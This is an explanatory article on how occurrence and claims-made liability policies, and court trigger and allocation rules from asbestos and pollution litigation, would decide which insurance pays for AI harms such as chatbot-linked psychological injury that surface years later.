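# Claims-made and occurrence insurance for AI harms that surface years later

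## How occurrence and claims-made policies decide which policy pays

Liability insurance pays the compensation that a business or professional owes to people it has harmed, along with the cost of defending the claim, up to the policy's limit. Policies usually run for one year, so a business that buys cover every year accumulates separate policies, often from several insurers and on different terms. Which policy pays a claim depends on the trigger, the event that must fall within a policy's dates for that policy to pay. An occurrence policy covers injury or damage that happens during its term, whenever the claim is made. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during its term, provided the injury or mistake behind them is not too old.

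The choice between an occurrence and a claims-made trigger matters a great deal for long-tail liability, which is liability for harm that appears, and leads to claims, many years after the conduct that caused it. Asbestos is the standard example. The choice hardly matters when a customer slips in a shop and sues within the month. Some harms from AI systems may surface late, and the trigger would then decide whether any policy pays for them.

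US businesses mostly get occurrence and claims-made coverage from different products. The commercial general liability (CGL) policy is the standard business policy for bodily injury and property damage to others, and insurers usually write it on an occurrence basis. Errors and omissions (E&O) policies cover losses caused by faulty professional or technology services, and directors and officers (D&O) policies cover wrongful acts by a company's leadership. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says both are typically claims-made and calls them essential for AI companies.

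### One ladder, two triggers

Suppose a ladder collapses in 2024 and the person who fell sues its maker in 2027. If the maker bought occurrence policies, the 2024 policy pays, even though it has expired and the maker may have changed insurers since. If the maker bought claims-made policies, the 2027 policy pays and the 2024 policy does not, because the claim arrived in 2027.

Under an occurrence policy, it does not matter when the maker built the ladder. The law professor Hogg explains in *The Tale of a Tail* (1998) that the event causing an injury can come years before the policy begins, as long as the injury happens during the policy period. The date of a fall is obvious, but courts had to decide what "during the policy period" means for a disease that develops over decades.

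The trigger also determines which year's limit and wording apply. An occurrence buyer in 2024 has to guess what limit will cover a judgment in 2027 or 2034. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for US insurers, used this point to promote a claims-made CGL form in the mid-1980s. Hogg reproduces a letter in which Minnesota's former insurance regulator recalls ISO's argument that growing businesses would have up-to-date limits for current claims. But under a claims-made policy, a 2027 claim is also subject to the 2027 policy's exclusions, including any that the insurer added after the ladder fell.

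In October 1985, New York's insurance department refused to approve the claims-made CGL form for general use. Its reasons still appear in New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Claims-made Policies; Scope Of Application; Minimum Standards*. The department found that claims-made cover tends to protect policyholders less than occurrence cover, is more confusing and can create gaps. It does allow the form for particular lines, including E&O, products and pollution liability, partly because of their long-tail exposure.

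### The parts of a claims-made policy

The standard claims-made CGL form, CG 00 02, covers the same kinds of injury as the occurrence form. PropertyCasualty360's *Differences between Claims-Made and Occurrence Forms* (2014) explains when the claims-made form applies. The injury must result from an "occurrence", which is roughly an accident, and must happen on or after the policy's retroactive date, if there is one, and before the policy ends. The claim for damages must first be made during the policy period or an extended reporting period.

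A claim counts as made when the policyholder or the insurer receives and records notice of it, or when the insurer settles, whichever is earlier. Later claims over the same person's injury count as made on the date of the first. If the person who fell claims medical bills in 2027 and dies of the injury in 2029, the estate's claim falls under the 2027 policy and is subject to what remains of that policy's limits.

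Claims by many people are harder to date. Some policies contain an aggregation clause, which treats related claims or losses as one when applying limits, deductibles or policy years. Berk (2013), in *Claims-Made Coverage and Mass Tort Claims*, describes a policy that treats all products with the same defect as a single occurrence. Insurers then disagree about which year applies. Those with later policies say every claim dates from the filing of the first class action, while the insurer whose policy was in force then says the claims come later, once a court certifies the class or somebody identifies its members. Berk, who represents policyholders, thinks the filing date is the logical one, since that is when somebody first demands compensation for the whole class. In litigation over St. Jude Medical's artificial heart valves, the primary insurer had put all the claims into one policy year.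 An excess insurer, which pays after the primary policy runs out, tried to escape that treatment, but a court rejected the attempt.

**The retroactive date** is the date before which conduct or injury is not covered. A 2027 policy with a retroactive date of January 1, 2025 would not pay for an injury that happened when a ladder collapsed in 2024. CG 00 02 applies the date to the injury, while E&O policies, according to Halbreich, apply it to the conduct. The E&O rule is stricter for slow harms because the mistake always comes before the injury.

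An insurer may set the retroactive date at the first day of the new policy, set it earlier, or leave it out. The first option suits a customer whose previous policies were all occurrence policies, since those still cover earlier injuries. A customer switching from another claims-made insurer needs the new policy to keep the old date. PropertyCasualty360 expects that insurers will rarely leave the date out, especially for products that might cause latent disease.

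Cover for past events therefore depends on renewal. As long as the ladder maker renews every year and keeps its original retroactive date, each new policy reaches back to that date. ISO's rules let an insurer move the date forward only with the policyholder's written consent, and only in a few situations, such as a change of insurer or a substantial change in the business that raises the risk. New York forbids any change while the policyholder stays with the same insurer.

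**A notice of circumstances** is a report of a likely future claim that assigns the claim to the policy in force when the report is made. If the maker learns in 2025 that a ladder has collapsed, and its policy allows such notice, it can notify the 2025 insurer, and a 2027 lawsuit over the collapse will then fall under the 2025 policy. This can be very useful to a policyholder who expects worse terms at the next renewal. Under the standard CGL form, however, notice of an occurrence is not notice of a claim, although early notice does lengthen the free reporting period that follows the policy.

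These clauses tend to require specific details. Quirk (2026), in *Dealing with Potential Claims Under Claims Made and Reported Policies*, describes how HRC Fertility warned its insurer, Evanston, in March 2019 that a former employee might sue. The policy required the notice to identify which insured people or entities might face the claim, and HRC named only itself. The employee sued HRC and several individuals in December 2020. Evanston covered HRC but refused to cover the individuals, and a federal court agreed with Evanston in 2025. Quirk, an insurance broker, points out that HRC did not have to send a notice. If it had waited, the policy in force in December 2020 could have covered everyone, subject to its own terms.

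Policyholders can face a similar problem under English law. CMS's *Ahmed v White & Co and Allianz* describes a 2025 High Court case in which an accounting firm had notified its insurer about specific claimants and investments. Later claims cannot easily be attached to such a narrow notice, which is awkward for anyone who suspects a product is causing harm but does not yet know to whom.

**The extended reporting period**, or tail cover, is extra time after a claims-made policy ends to make claims for earlier events. It adds no cover for new injuries. CG 00 02 gives 60 days free for events the insurer has not heard of, and five years for occurrences that the policyholder reports within 60 days of the policy's end. A policyholder can also buy an unlimited period for at most 200% of the last annual premium, but must ask for it within the same 60 days.

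New York sets a lower minimum for the claims-made policies it regulates. The insurer must automatically give 60 days of extended reporting and offer three years, or one year for some lines, including D&O and pollution. A harm that takes ten years to surface would fall outside all of these periods except the unlimited one.

### What each policy costs

Both arrangements can cover the same claims, but they differ in when the insurer sets the price, as a small invented example shows.

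Each year's activity causes injuries in that year, and the resulting claims would cost 100 at first-year prices. Of these claims, 40% arrive in the same year, 30% a year later, 20% after two years and 10% after three. Claim costs rise 10% a year, and the year a claim arrives determines its cost. We ignore interest, expenses and profit, so a policy's price equals the cost of the claims the insurer expects to pay. We count years from 0 and write rₖ for the share of claims that arrive after k years.

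An occurrence policy for year t has to pay for that year's injuries at every delay, so it costs

100 × 1.1ᵗ × Σ rₖ × 1.1ᵏ, summing over all delays k.

A claims-made policy for year t, with its retroactive date at the start of year 0, pays only for claims that arrive in year t, all at that year's prices. It costs

100 × 1.1ᵗ × Σ rₖ, summing over k from 0 to t.

In year 0 the policy covers no injuries from earlier years, so only the 40% counts. By year 3 it covers claims from four years of activity, and the shares add up to 100%.

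| | Occurrence | Claims-made |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 110.5 | 40.0 |
| Year 1 | 121.6 | 77.0 |
| Year 2 | 133.7 | 108.9 |
| Year 3 | 147.1 | 133.1 |
| Tail cover at the end | none needed | 153.9 |
| Total | 512.9 | 512.9 |

If the business stops after four years, it needs tail cover for claims not yet made, which come to roughly 88, 48 and 18 over the next three years. With the tail included, the claims-made and occurrence totals match. A buyer who compares only the first premiums, 40 for claims-made and 110.5 for occurrence, may not notice that the other claims-made costs come later.

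The actuarial version of this argument comes from Marker and Mohl, in *Rating Claims-Made Insurance Policies*. Mohl worked for St. Paul Fire and Marine, then the largest US medical malpractice insurer. According to McManus, in the same work, St. Paul moved all its medical liability business to claims-made policies in 1975. It did so because costs were rising so fast that misjudging claims not yet reported could have endangered the whole company.

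The first of Marker and Mohl's five principles is that a claims-made policy should always cost less than an occurrence policy while claim costs are rising. In their example, claims at each of five reporting delays cost $200 last year and the insurer expects a rise of $20 a year, so next year's mature claims-made policy costs $1,100 and the occurrence policy $1,300. Their second principle is that an unexpected change in the trend causes a larger error in the occurrence price, because that price depends on a longer forecast. If the rise turns out to be $30 a year, claim costs exceed the claims-made price by 4.5% and the occurrence price by 11.5%.

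The third applies when claims start arriving later than they used to. A mature claims-made policy still covers the same total in claims each year, so its price stays right, while the occurrence price in the example falls 6.2% short. If both surprises happen at once, the occurrence shortfall reaches 17.7% and the claims-made shortfall stays at 4.5%. This is probably the most relevant of the five for a new kind of harm, where nobody knows the reporting pattern.

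The last two follow from the same timing. A claims-made insurer needs no reserve for injuries that have happened but haven't been reported, whereas the occurrence insurer in the invented example would hold $2,400 for them after five years. The claims-made insurer also earns less from investing premiums, because it holds the money for a shorter time. The example leaves out this investment income, which could let an insurer charge less today for an occurrence policy whose claims fall due years later.

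If claim costs double unexpectedly after the fourth policy year, the occurrence insurers will pay 666.8 in claims after collecting 512.9 in premiums. They must cover the 153.9 shortfall themselves because they cannot raise premiums on policies they have already sold. The claims-made insurers have collected 359 in premiums and paid 359 in claims, and they owe nothing more unless they have already sold tail coverage at the old price. If the business is still running, its insurer can raise the price of a fifth claims-made policy from 146.4 to 292.8 or stop offering cover. The risk returns to the policyholder, and to the victim if the policyholder cannot pay. An insurer that can stop offering cover before slow harms turn into claims also has less reason to press for precautions against them.

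Economists have described this transfer as the purpose of claims-made policies. *Claims-Made and Reported Policies and Insurer Profitability in Medical Malpractice* cites Doherty (1991) for the view that insurers designed these policies to reduce uncertainty they could not diversify away. A jump in court awards affects every old policy at once, so selling more policies does not spread the risk.

Rules about tail cover return part of the risk to the insurer. After the doubling, the tail in the example is worth 307.8. An insurer that declined to renew a CG 00 02 policy would have to offer that tail for no more than 200% of the last premium, or 266.2. New York goes further for the policies it regulates and generally ties the tail's price to the rates in force when the policy began. Marker and Mohl report that St. Paul worried early on about giving doctors a right to convert to something like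 occurrence cover whenever they wished, so it sold the tail in three annual instalments and priced each separately. It made an exception, with a single payment, for doctors who died, became disabled or retired.

### How claims-made cover fails

The equality in the table holds only if the policyholder keeps the same retroactive date, renews on the same terms, reports on time and buys the tail at the end. In practice, policyholders lose cover at each of these steps.

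Buyers often get a later retroactive date when they change insurers. The new insurer offers a first-year price with a retroactive date to match, and the buyer loses cover for earlier injuries unless it also buys tail cover from the old insurer. Mergers can create a similar gap. The acquired company buys tail cover for conduct before the closing date, and the acquirer buys a new policy for conduct after it. Halbreich warns that a claim alleging wrongdoing both before and after that date can fall outside both policies.

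A new exclusion can remove claims-made cover even if the retroactive date and the insurer stay the same. If the maker's insurer excludes aluminum ladders at the 2026 renewal, the 2027 policy will not pay for an aluminum ladder that collapsed in 2024, although the maker paid for cover throughout. The exclusion would not affect an occurrence policy from 2024. Halbreich says insurers are increasingly narrowing cover for AI risks in this way, and that a policyholder may then benefit from linking a new claim to an older one under a broader policy.

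After a non-renewal, the policyholder has to look for a new insurer willing to accept the old retroactive date, and Agency Checklists notes that new insurers may be reluctant. A steep enough price increase has the same effect without counting as non-renewal. Between 1999 and 2001, the benefits consultancy Segal had more than $21 million in paid claims, against $1.52 million in premiums. Its Lloyd's underwriters then offered to renew its $5 million primary policy for $3.25 million a year, up from $218,500, and to raise the deductible from $250,000 to $7.5 million per claim, more than the policy's limit. Segal called this a refusal to renew and asked to buy tail cover. Under the policy, quoting a different premium or deductible did not count as refusing to renew, and Ellerin (2005), in *Segal Co. v Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's, London*, held for a New York appeals court that Segal had no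 right to the tail. New York's minimum standards did not apply because they exempt policies that brokers place with insurers not licensed in the state.

Many claims-made policies also require the policyholder to report the claim during the term or shortly afterwards, and courts enforce this strictly. Harvard had a $25 million primary policy and a $15 million excess policy from Zurich when a student organization sued it in 2014 over its admissions. It told the primary insurer in time but lost the excess cover because it missed Zurich's deadline, which was 90 days after the policy ended, according to Insurance Journal's *Zurich American Off the Hook on Harvard's Legal Costs* (2023). Moody (2023) explains in *First Circuit Holds That Notice Provisions in Claims Made Policies* that, under Massachusetts law, it made no difference that Zurich might have learned of such a famous lawsuit some other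 way.

Courts can be more lenient about deadlines inside the policy period. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Insured's Failure to Provide Notice Absolves Insurer* (2025) summarizes an October 2025 case over a leaking petroleum tank, whose owner had seven days to report pollution and took eight months. National Law Review reports that the court would have let the owner keep its cover if the owner had shown that the delay did not harm the insurer. The owner offered that evidence too late and lost.

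Neither of the law firm Callister's two insurers covered a malpractice claim, although the firm had been fairly open with both. In 2013 Callister moved from Ironshore to Old Republic and disclosed the possible claim in its application. When the client sued in 2014, Ironshore refused to pay because Callister had mentioned the matter only in application forms and never sent a formal notice. Old Republic refused because its application excluded coverage for any matter disclosed in it. Quirk reports that a federal court upheld both refusals.

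A firm that closes has no next policy. When Hahnemann University Hospital in Philadelphia shut in 2019, its doctors discovered that their insurance was claims-made. A previous owner had provided occurrence cover, and Advisory Board (2020) reports that the later owner replaced it with the cheaper claims-made kind. Nearly 1,000 current and former residents and attending physicians stood to lose protection for care they had already given. AAMC's *Displaced Hahnemann residents and attending physicians may soon lose liability insurance* reports that one resident received a quote of more than $65,000 for individual tail cover. AAMC's *Bankruptcy court approves request from Hahnemann owners to purchase liability insurance* reports that in March 2020 a bankruptcy judge let the owners spend $6.2 million of the hospital's remaining assets on tail cover for everyone. The owners could afford it partly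 because they had collected more of the hospital's unpaid bills than they expected.

If a bankrupt or closed firm does not buy tail cover, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations let the individuals covered by its policy buy their own within 120 days. The rule applies to E&O and professional liability, among others, but not to products liability. If the ladder maker closed in 2026 without tail cover, the person who fell would have no policy to cover the claim and no business to sue in 2027. An occurrence policy from 2024 would still pay if its insurer was still solvent.

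## How asbestos and pollution tested occurrence policies

An injury from asbestos, unlike one from a fall, has no obvious date. In *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc.* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how asbestosis develops. Inhaled fibers lodge in the lungs, and scar tissue forms around them. Lungs have spare capacity, so a worker can have many of these scars without noticing, but breathing becomes difficult if enough build up. Victims had typically breathed fibers for at least ten years, and usually for 20 or more, but some people who worked around asbestos for 40 years never fell ill.

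In the decades between a worker's exposure to asbestos and diagnosis, a manufacturer might buy dozens of policies from several insurers. Each covered bodily injury "during the policy period", but none specified whether a microscopic scar counted as an injury. The question became expensive after 1973, when a federal appeals court held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that asbestos makers could be jointly liable for failing to warn workers. By the summer of 1979, one manufacturer, Forty-Eight Insulations, was facing more than 1,370 suits. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* (Abraham, 2021) attributes most of the fundamental changes in US tort and insurance law over the previous 50 years to long-tail claims, and suggests that new technologies may present courts with similar challenges.

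### Four ways to date an injury

Courts came up with four rules. To compare them, suppose a worker breathed asbestos fibers from 1960 to 1969. Medical evidence later shows that scarring began in 1962 and continued, and the disease became diagnosable in 1985.

| Rule | What counts as injury | Policies that must pay |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Breathing in the fibers | 1960 to 1969 |
| Manifestation | Disease that a doctor could diagnose | 1985 |
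| Injury in fact | Harm that medical evidence can show, even in retrospect | 1962 to 1985 |
| Continuous trigger | Every stage from first exposure to manifestation | 1960 to 1985 |

Forty-Eight Insulations made asbestos products from 1923 to 1970 and had liability insurance from 1955. Insurance Company of North America (INA), its insurer until 1972, argued that injury happens when the disease becomes apparent. Diseases diagnosed after 1972 would then have fallen under other companies' policies. INA and its allies said this would treat asbestosis like any other disease. They also said that limits and deductibles would make no sense if many policies could cover a single illness.

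The Sixth Circuit held that exposure to asbestos triggered coverage. The medical witnesses agreed that fibers damage tissue soon after a worker inhales them, and one of them, George Wright, said a tissue specialist would already call that damage a disease. The court also wanted coverage to match the lawsuits, which were about manufacturers' failure to warn over many years. By the time workers fell ill, a manufacturer would probably be unable to buy coverage for asbestos.

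The judges considered holding a hearing for each worker to determine when the lungs' defenses had failed. Nobody wanted this, because hearings in thousands of cases would have cost too much and doctors could hardly have dated the failure anyway.

**Continuous trigger.** Keene Corporation made insulation containing asbestos from 1948 to 1972 and was a defendant in more than 6,000 suits. The policies in its case began only in December 1961. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit judged the exposure and manifestation rules by what each would leave uncovered.

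If only exposure counted, Keene would have no insurance for workers who breathed the fibers before it bought a policy, even if they fell ill while it was insured. If only manifestation counted, its cover would end in about 1976, because insurers had by then recognized the danger and stopped selling adequate asbestos cover, although thousands of people were still going to fall ill. The court thought Keene had paid to be free of both risks. It therefore held that inhalation, the fibers' continued presence in the lungs, and manifestation each trigger coverage.

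Hartford, one of Keene's four insurers, objected that this gave Keene insurance it had never paid for. The court answered that each policy required the insurer to pay "all sums" Keene owed for an injury, with no reduction if part of the injury occurred outside the policy's dates. Judge Wald, who concurred in part, would have made Keene bear a share of the costs for the years it was uninsured.

The First Circuit adopted the manifestation rule in *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982). Eagle-Picher had no liability insurance for its asbestos products before 1968 and stopped making them in 1971 or 1972. Most of the exposure happened before it had any cover, but most of the claims came later. One expert said that more than 90% of city dwellers had asbestos-related scarring, which often never leads to disease, and the court doubted that any of them would say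 they had an injury. The court also thought the D.C. Circuit had put too much weight on a presumed wish to maximize coverage.

The First Circuit dated the injury from when the disease became "reasonably capable of medical diagnosis", whether or not anyone had diagnosed it. The parties were back in court five years later, and the court acknowledged that fixing the date had been "no easy task", though the rule sounds simpler than tracing fibers through the lungs. The rule's greater weakness is that insurers can stop selling cover once the first victims fall ill, which is also how a policyholder loses claims-made cover.

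**Injury in fact.** American Home Products faced 54 suits over six drugs, and every injury had come to light after its cover from Liberty Mutual ended in November 1976. In *American Home Products Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1984), the Second Circuit rejected both sides' readings, one of which dated the injury to exposure and the other to its discovery. The court reasoned that exposure is a cause of injury, not the injury, and that an injury can exist well before anyone notices it. The policy in force when the harm happened must therefore pay, even if doctors can establish the date only in retrospect.

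This is probably the most faithful reading of the words, but it also takes the most work to apply, because somebody has to examine each drug and each patient. The court declined to say whether Liberty owed anything in any of the 54 suits, since that depended on evidence nobody had yet presented.

The three asbestos rulings look less contradictory when compared with the dates each company was insured. Forty-Eight had cover during much of the exposure and Eagle-Picher during the illnesses, while Keene had gaps at both ends. Each court chose a rule that gave the company before it substantial cover, and all three invoked the principle that ambiguous policy wording is read against the insurer.

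### Where the courts have settled

The continuous trigger has since become the most common trigger for bodily injury. In *Westfield Insurance Company v. Sistersville Tank Works, Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia counted 16 jurisdictions that use it and found none that still uses manifestation for bodily injury. A few states use exposure or injury in fact.

Westfield, the insurer in the case, covered a tank manufacturer from 1985 to 2010. Between 2014 and 2016, doctors diagnosed cancer in three men who had worked near the manufacturer's tanks at various times between 1960 and 2006. Under a manifestation rule, 25 years of policies would have paid nothing. Justice Hutchison wrote for the court that such a rule would in effect turn an occurrence policy into a claims-made one.

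Hutchison relied heavily on the history of the 1966 CGL form, which introduced the "occurrence" wording. A 1960 draft had assigned an entire injury to the date it first became manifest. Industry committees rejected this, partly because an insurer could then cancel the policy after the first notice of injury and leave the policyholder without cover for everyone else hurt by the same exposure. Three of the drafters later wrote articles saying that more than one policy might cover a slow injury, and all three gave inhaling noxious fumes as an example. This is good evidence for the continuous trigger but weaker evidence that each policy should pay the whole loss, since the drafters also wrote that each policy would cover the injury happening in its own period.

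### Who pays for which years

After a court decides that 20 policies cover a disease, it must allocate the loss. Under the all sums approach, any triggered policy pays the full loss up to its limit, and the insurers can then seek contributions from one another. Under the pro rata approach, each policy period is allocated only its share of the loss.

Suppose a $10 million loss develops evenly over 20 years, and the firm had ten one-year policies during that time, each with a $2 million limit. Pro rata allocation assigns $500,000 to each year, so insurers pay $5 million for the ten insured years and the firm pays the other $5 million. Under all sums allocation, the firm can collect $2 million from one policy and then move on to the next, so five policies cover the whole loss.

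That result depends on "stacking", or combining the limits of several years' policies. The D.C. Circuit did not allow stacking in Keene's case and held that only one policy's limits could apply to each injury. Under that rule, if the $10 million loss were a single injury, the firm would recover $2 million, less than under pro rata. The rule was less serious for Keene because it faced thousands of separate injuries and could choose a policy for each.

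Under pro rata, low policy limits can also leave part of a loss uncovered, even for a firm that bought insurance every year. *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies* gives an example. It appeared in The ALI Adviser, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of US law. In the example, a $40 million asbestos loss is spread over ten years, at $4 million a year. The firm's limit was only $500,000 in each of the first four years, so those policies pay $2 million of the $16 million assigned to them. The firm recovers $26 million in total. Its limits for all ten years add up to $62 million, so all sums with stacking would have covered the whole loss. Old policies often have low limits, so this is a practical problem for any harm that takes decades to appear.

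The Institute nevertheless made pro rata its default rule in 2018, as most courts considering the question had done. It argues mainly that all sums is unfair to policyholders who were insured for longer. In the $10 million example, a firm with 20 years of insurance would recover no more than the firm with ten. Supporters of all sums reply that insurers wrote the words "all sums" and could have added a formula for dividing losses. The Institute accepts that the old wording allows either reading, and would follow a policy that sets its own method.

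Some courts leave years in which nobody sold the relevant insurance out of the calculation. If that was true of five of the firm's ten uninsured years, these courts would divide the $10 million by 15 instead of 20, and the firm would recover about $6.7 million.

New York's highest court refused to do this in *Keyspan Gas East Corporation v. Munich Reinsurance America, Inc.* (2018). Tar had leaked into the ground from two Long Island gas plants that began operating in the late 1880s and early 1900s. Century Indemnity insured their owner from 1953 to 1969. KeySpan, which inherited the cleanup, argued that Century's share should be calculated without the years before about 1925, when utilities could not buy this kind of insurance, and the years after insurers began excluding pollution in the 1970s. The court held that Century had agreed to cover damage during its own policy periods and had received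 no premium for any other year, so KeySpan had to bear the rest of the cost.

The ruling is hard on a company that would have bought insurance if it could, but leaving out the years when cover was unavailable would charge Century for a risk that insurers had openly declined. By the Institute's count, courts that use pro rata allocation are evenly split on this point. When courts that use all sums are included, a majority do not charge policyholders for those years.

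New York does not apply pro rata to every policy, either. In *Viking Pump* (2016), it required all sums because the policies contained clauses that provided for several policies covering the same loss. A firm may therefore have to find the exact wording of policies it bought decades ago before it knows what they are worth. The insurers that sold them must also have survived, and Policyholder Pulse's *Long-Tail Claims*, from a law firm that represents policyholders, warns that fewer of those insurers remain every year.

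### Pollution

Groundwater damage from leaking waste raises the same dating problem as lung damage from asbestos. In *Montrose Chemical v. Admiral* (1995), the California Supreme Court applied the continuous trigger to both kinds of harm. The dispute was over whether four CGL policies required Admiral to defend Montrose, a chemical company. The court held that damage continuing through several policy periods is potentially covered by all the policies in force during those periods.

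Pennsylvania has been more cautious. Its supreme court adopted the continuous trigger for asbestos and silica disease in 1993, but in *Pennsylvania National Mutual v. St. John* (2014) it declined to extend the rule to a dairy herd whose drinking water was contaminated because of faulty plumbing. Only the policy in force when the harm first became apparent had to pay. The case concerned property damage, so it does not contradict West Virginia's approach to bodily injury, but it suggests that a court that accepts the continuous trigger for asbestos may still refuse it for a new kind of slow harm.

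Insurers responded to pollution mainly by excluding it. From the early 1970s, CGL policies generally covered only "sudden and accidental" pollution. Insurers complained that courts stretched those words to cover gradual leaks. In *Liability Insurance* (1986), Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined one case the insurers cited and found that the court had extended the words only to a deliberate act with unexpected results, not to gradual leaks. Insurers had by then dropped most pollution cover, and the 1986 CGL forms contained a much broader exclusion. Policyholders could buy some of the cover back if they found an insurer willing to sell it.

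### The 1986 claims-made form

GAO interviewed 12 insurance and buyers' organizations in the summer of 1986, while businesses across the country were struggling to find liability cover. Insurers said they had never meant to pay claims "forever after" a policy expired. That is hard to accept fully, because the drafting history shows that the 1966 drafters expected some injuries to surface late. They didn't foresee how many there would be or how much they would cost.

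Insurers also feared that courts would apply a single policy's per-occurrence limit many times over. If a town drank from a poisoned water supply, a court might count each glass of water as a separate occurrence. ISO therefore added aggregate limits, which cap the total a policy pays for its term, to the parts of the CGL policy that lacked them. These limits and the broader pollution exclusion applied to both the occurrence form and the new claims-made form.

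The claims-made form dealt with the dating problem because a claim usually arrives on a known day, when only one policy is in force. If an insurer used a "laser endorsement" to exclude a product at renewal, ISO's rules required the insurer to provide the short free tail for earlier injuries from that product and to offer to sell the unlimited tail.

Buyers' groups told GAO that the cost of a tail would lock policyholders into their insurers. They also worried that a firm that notified its insurer of every mishap would look dangerous, while one that reported too little might lose cover. By September 1986, 39 states had approved both the claims-made and occurrence forms, five had approved only the occurrence form, five had not acted and Hawaii had rejected both.

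California and other plaintiffs alleged that US insurers and reinsurers, together with reinsurers in London, had conspired to force the change by boycotting ISO's occurrence form. Reinsurers insure insurers, so a primary insurer would struggle to keep selling a policy that they refused to support. The defendants relied partly on a federal law that exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust rules. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Hartford Fire Insurance Co et al v California et al* (1993). Ballotpedia's entry on the case reports that the justices voted five to four to affirm part of the lower court's ruling, reverse part and send the case back. They were deciding whether the suit could go ahead, so the ruling did not establish that a boycott had taken place.

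When US insurers stopped selling high layers of liability cover in the mid-1980s, large companies financed two new insurers in Bermuda, ACE and XL. Their policy, known as the Bermuda Form, combines features of occurrence and claims-made cover. The injury must happen after a fixed start date, similar to the retroactive date in a claims-made policy, and the policyholder must report the occurrence during the policy's term. The policyholder can report many similar injuries from one product as a single occurrence, so that policy also covers later injuries in the same batch. This suits a drug company that expects many claims, and it avoids dividing liability for one disease among 25 annual policies.

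The new claims-made form also affected old occurrence policies. Hogg describes a spill in 1985 that damages land continuously until somebody claims in 1992. The 1985 occurrence policy has a $1 million limit, and the claims-made policies bought afterwards do not cover the spill. Insurers argued that the 1985 insurer owed only one-eighth of a $1 million loss, or $125,000, because the damage had continued through eight years. Hogg called this "progressively disappearing coverage" and noted that the industry had assured regulators in 1985 and 1986 that the new form would not affect existing occurrence cover. New York's highest court accepted a similar calculation 20 years later in KeySpan's case, although the gap in cover there came from missing pollution insurance. A business that switches from occurrence to claims-made policies can therefore lose some of the value of its old policies, depending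 on which state's law applies.

Insurers write most commercial general liability (CGL) policies on an occurrence basis, according to Stanovich's *Claims-Made Policies* (2023). GAO described the claims-made form as an alternative, and PropertyCasualty360's *Claims Made CGL Form* (2014) compares 2013 editions of both forms. Hogg's statement that claims-made cover replaced occurrence cover in 1986 is therefore wrong for general liability as a whole, though it may describe what large, diversified businesses could buy at the time.

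Claims-made cover became much more common in medical malpractice and professional liability than in general liability, partly because most general liability claims are for falls, fires and other accidents that surface quickly. Buyers also disliked the gaps in claims-made cover, and some regulators, including New York's, resisted it. Insurers had less need to insist on it once the occurrence form had aggregate limits and a broad pollution exclusion, which removed much of the exposure that had frightened them.

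## When an AI harm happens and which policy would cover it

Courts that dated asbestos injuries had to choose among the dates of exposure, scarring and diagnosis. An AI harm can have more possible dates. Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model in 2023 and releases it in January 2024. Hospitals use it that month to read scans, and it misses a slowly progressing disease in some patients. Their health declines from 2024 to 2029, doctors discover the errors in 2030, and the patients sue in 2031.

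| Event | Year | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2023 | Whether the mistake came before an E&O policy's retroactive date |
| Release | 2024 | The same, and the final deadline for suing in the EU |
| Use | 2024 | The start of exposure under a continuous trigger |
| Injury | 2024 to 2029 | Which occurrence policies pay |
| Discovery | 2030 | When a notice of circumstances becomes possible |
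| Claim | 2031 | Which claims-made policy pays |

Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Coverage under an occurrence policy would depend on when the delay began to injure him, which may be well after the conversation and well before the lawsuit.

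### Psychological injury from chatbots

Other lawsuits describe harm that built up over months. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) reports that the parents of a 13-year-old North Carolina girl sued Google after she had talked to its AI about suicide for months. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blames a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a settlement looked likely, which would end the case without a finding on when the boy's injury began.

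*How CGL Policies May Respond To Novel AI Psychosis Claims* (Law360, 2025), by lawyers at the firm Wiley, considers how these policies would treat "AI psychosis", an emerging label for a break from reality after long and intimate use of a chatbot. CGL policies generally define an occurrence as an accident, including "continuous or repeated exposure to conditions", that causes injury the policyholder neither expected nor intended. The article notes that AI psychosis seems to follow prolonged and continuous exposure, so it fits the first half of that definition fairly well.

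A court that applied the continuous trigger would find that the harm triggered every policy in force from the first harmful conversation until the illness became apparent. If someone started using a chatbot in autumn 2025 and fell ill the next spring, that could include a 2025 policy without an AI exclusion and a 2026 policy with one. Chat logs can date the exposure far more precisely than anyone could date exposure to asbestos fibers, but they are much less useful for showing when distress became an illness, especially if the user was already unwell.

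The injury must also be a "bodily injury", which most policies define as bodily injury, sickness or disease that occurs during the policy period. The Wiley lawyers cite a 2011 New Jersey decision that accepted emotional distress alone, but other courts require physical symptoms or a medical diagnosis. That requirement could affect the date of the injury as well as whether it is covered. If a court recognizes no injury until insomnia or weight loss appears, the earlier months of distress may not trigger any policy.

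Whether the developer expected the injury may depend on the product. General chatbots have extensive guardrails, which supports the argument that any harm was unexpected. The lawyers think this argument is harder to make for companies that build on another company's model to serve children or people in mental health treatment, particularly if the product tries to maximize engagement. Some courts ask what the company actually expected, while others apply an objective standard that makes coverage easier to lose.

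A CGL policy's exclusion for professional services may also apply to a therapy chatbot. A 2018 federal appeals decision suggests that such an exclusion can cover a machine's failure as well as a person's. The developer would then need professional liability cover, which is usually claims-made, so the exclusion could also change the trigger.

### Can deliberate design be an accident?

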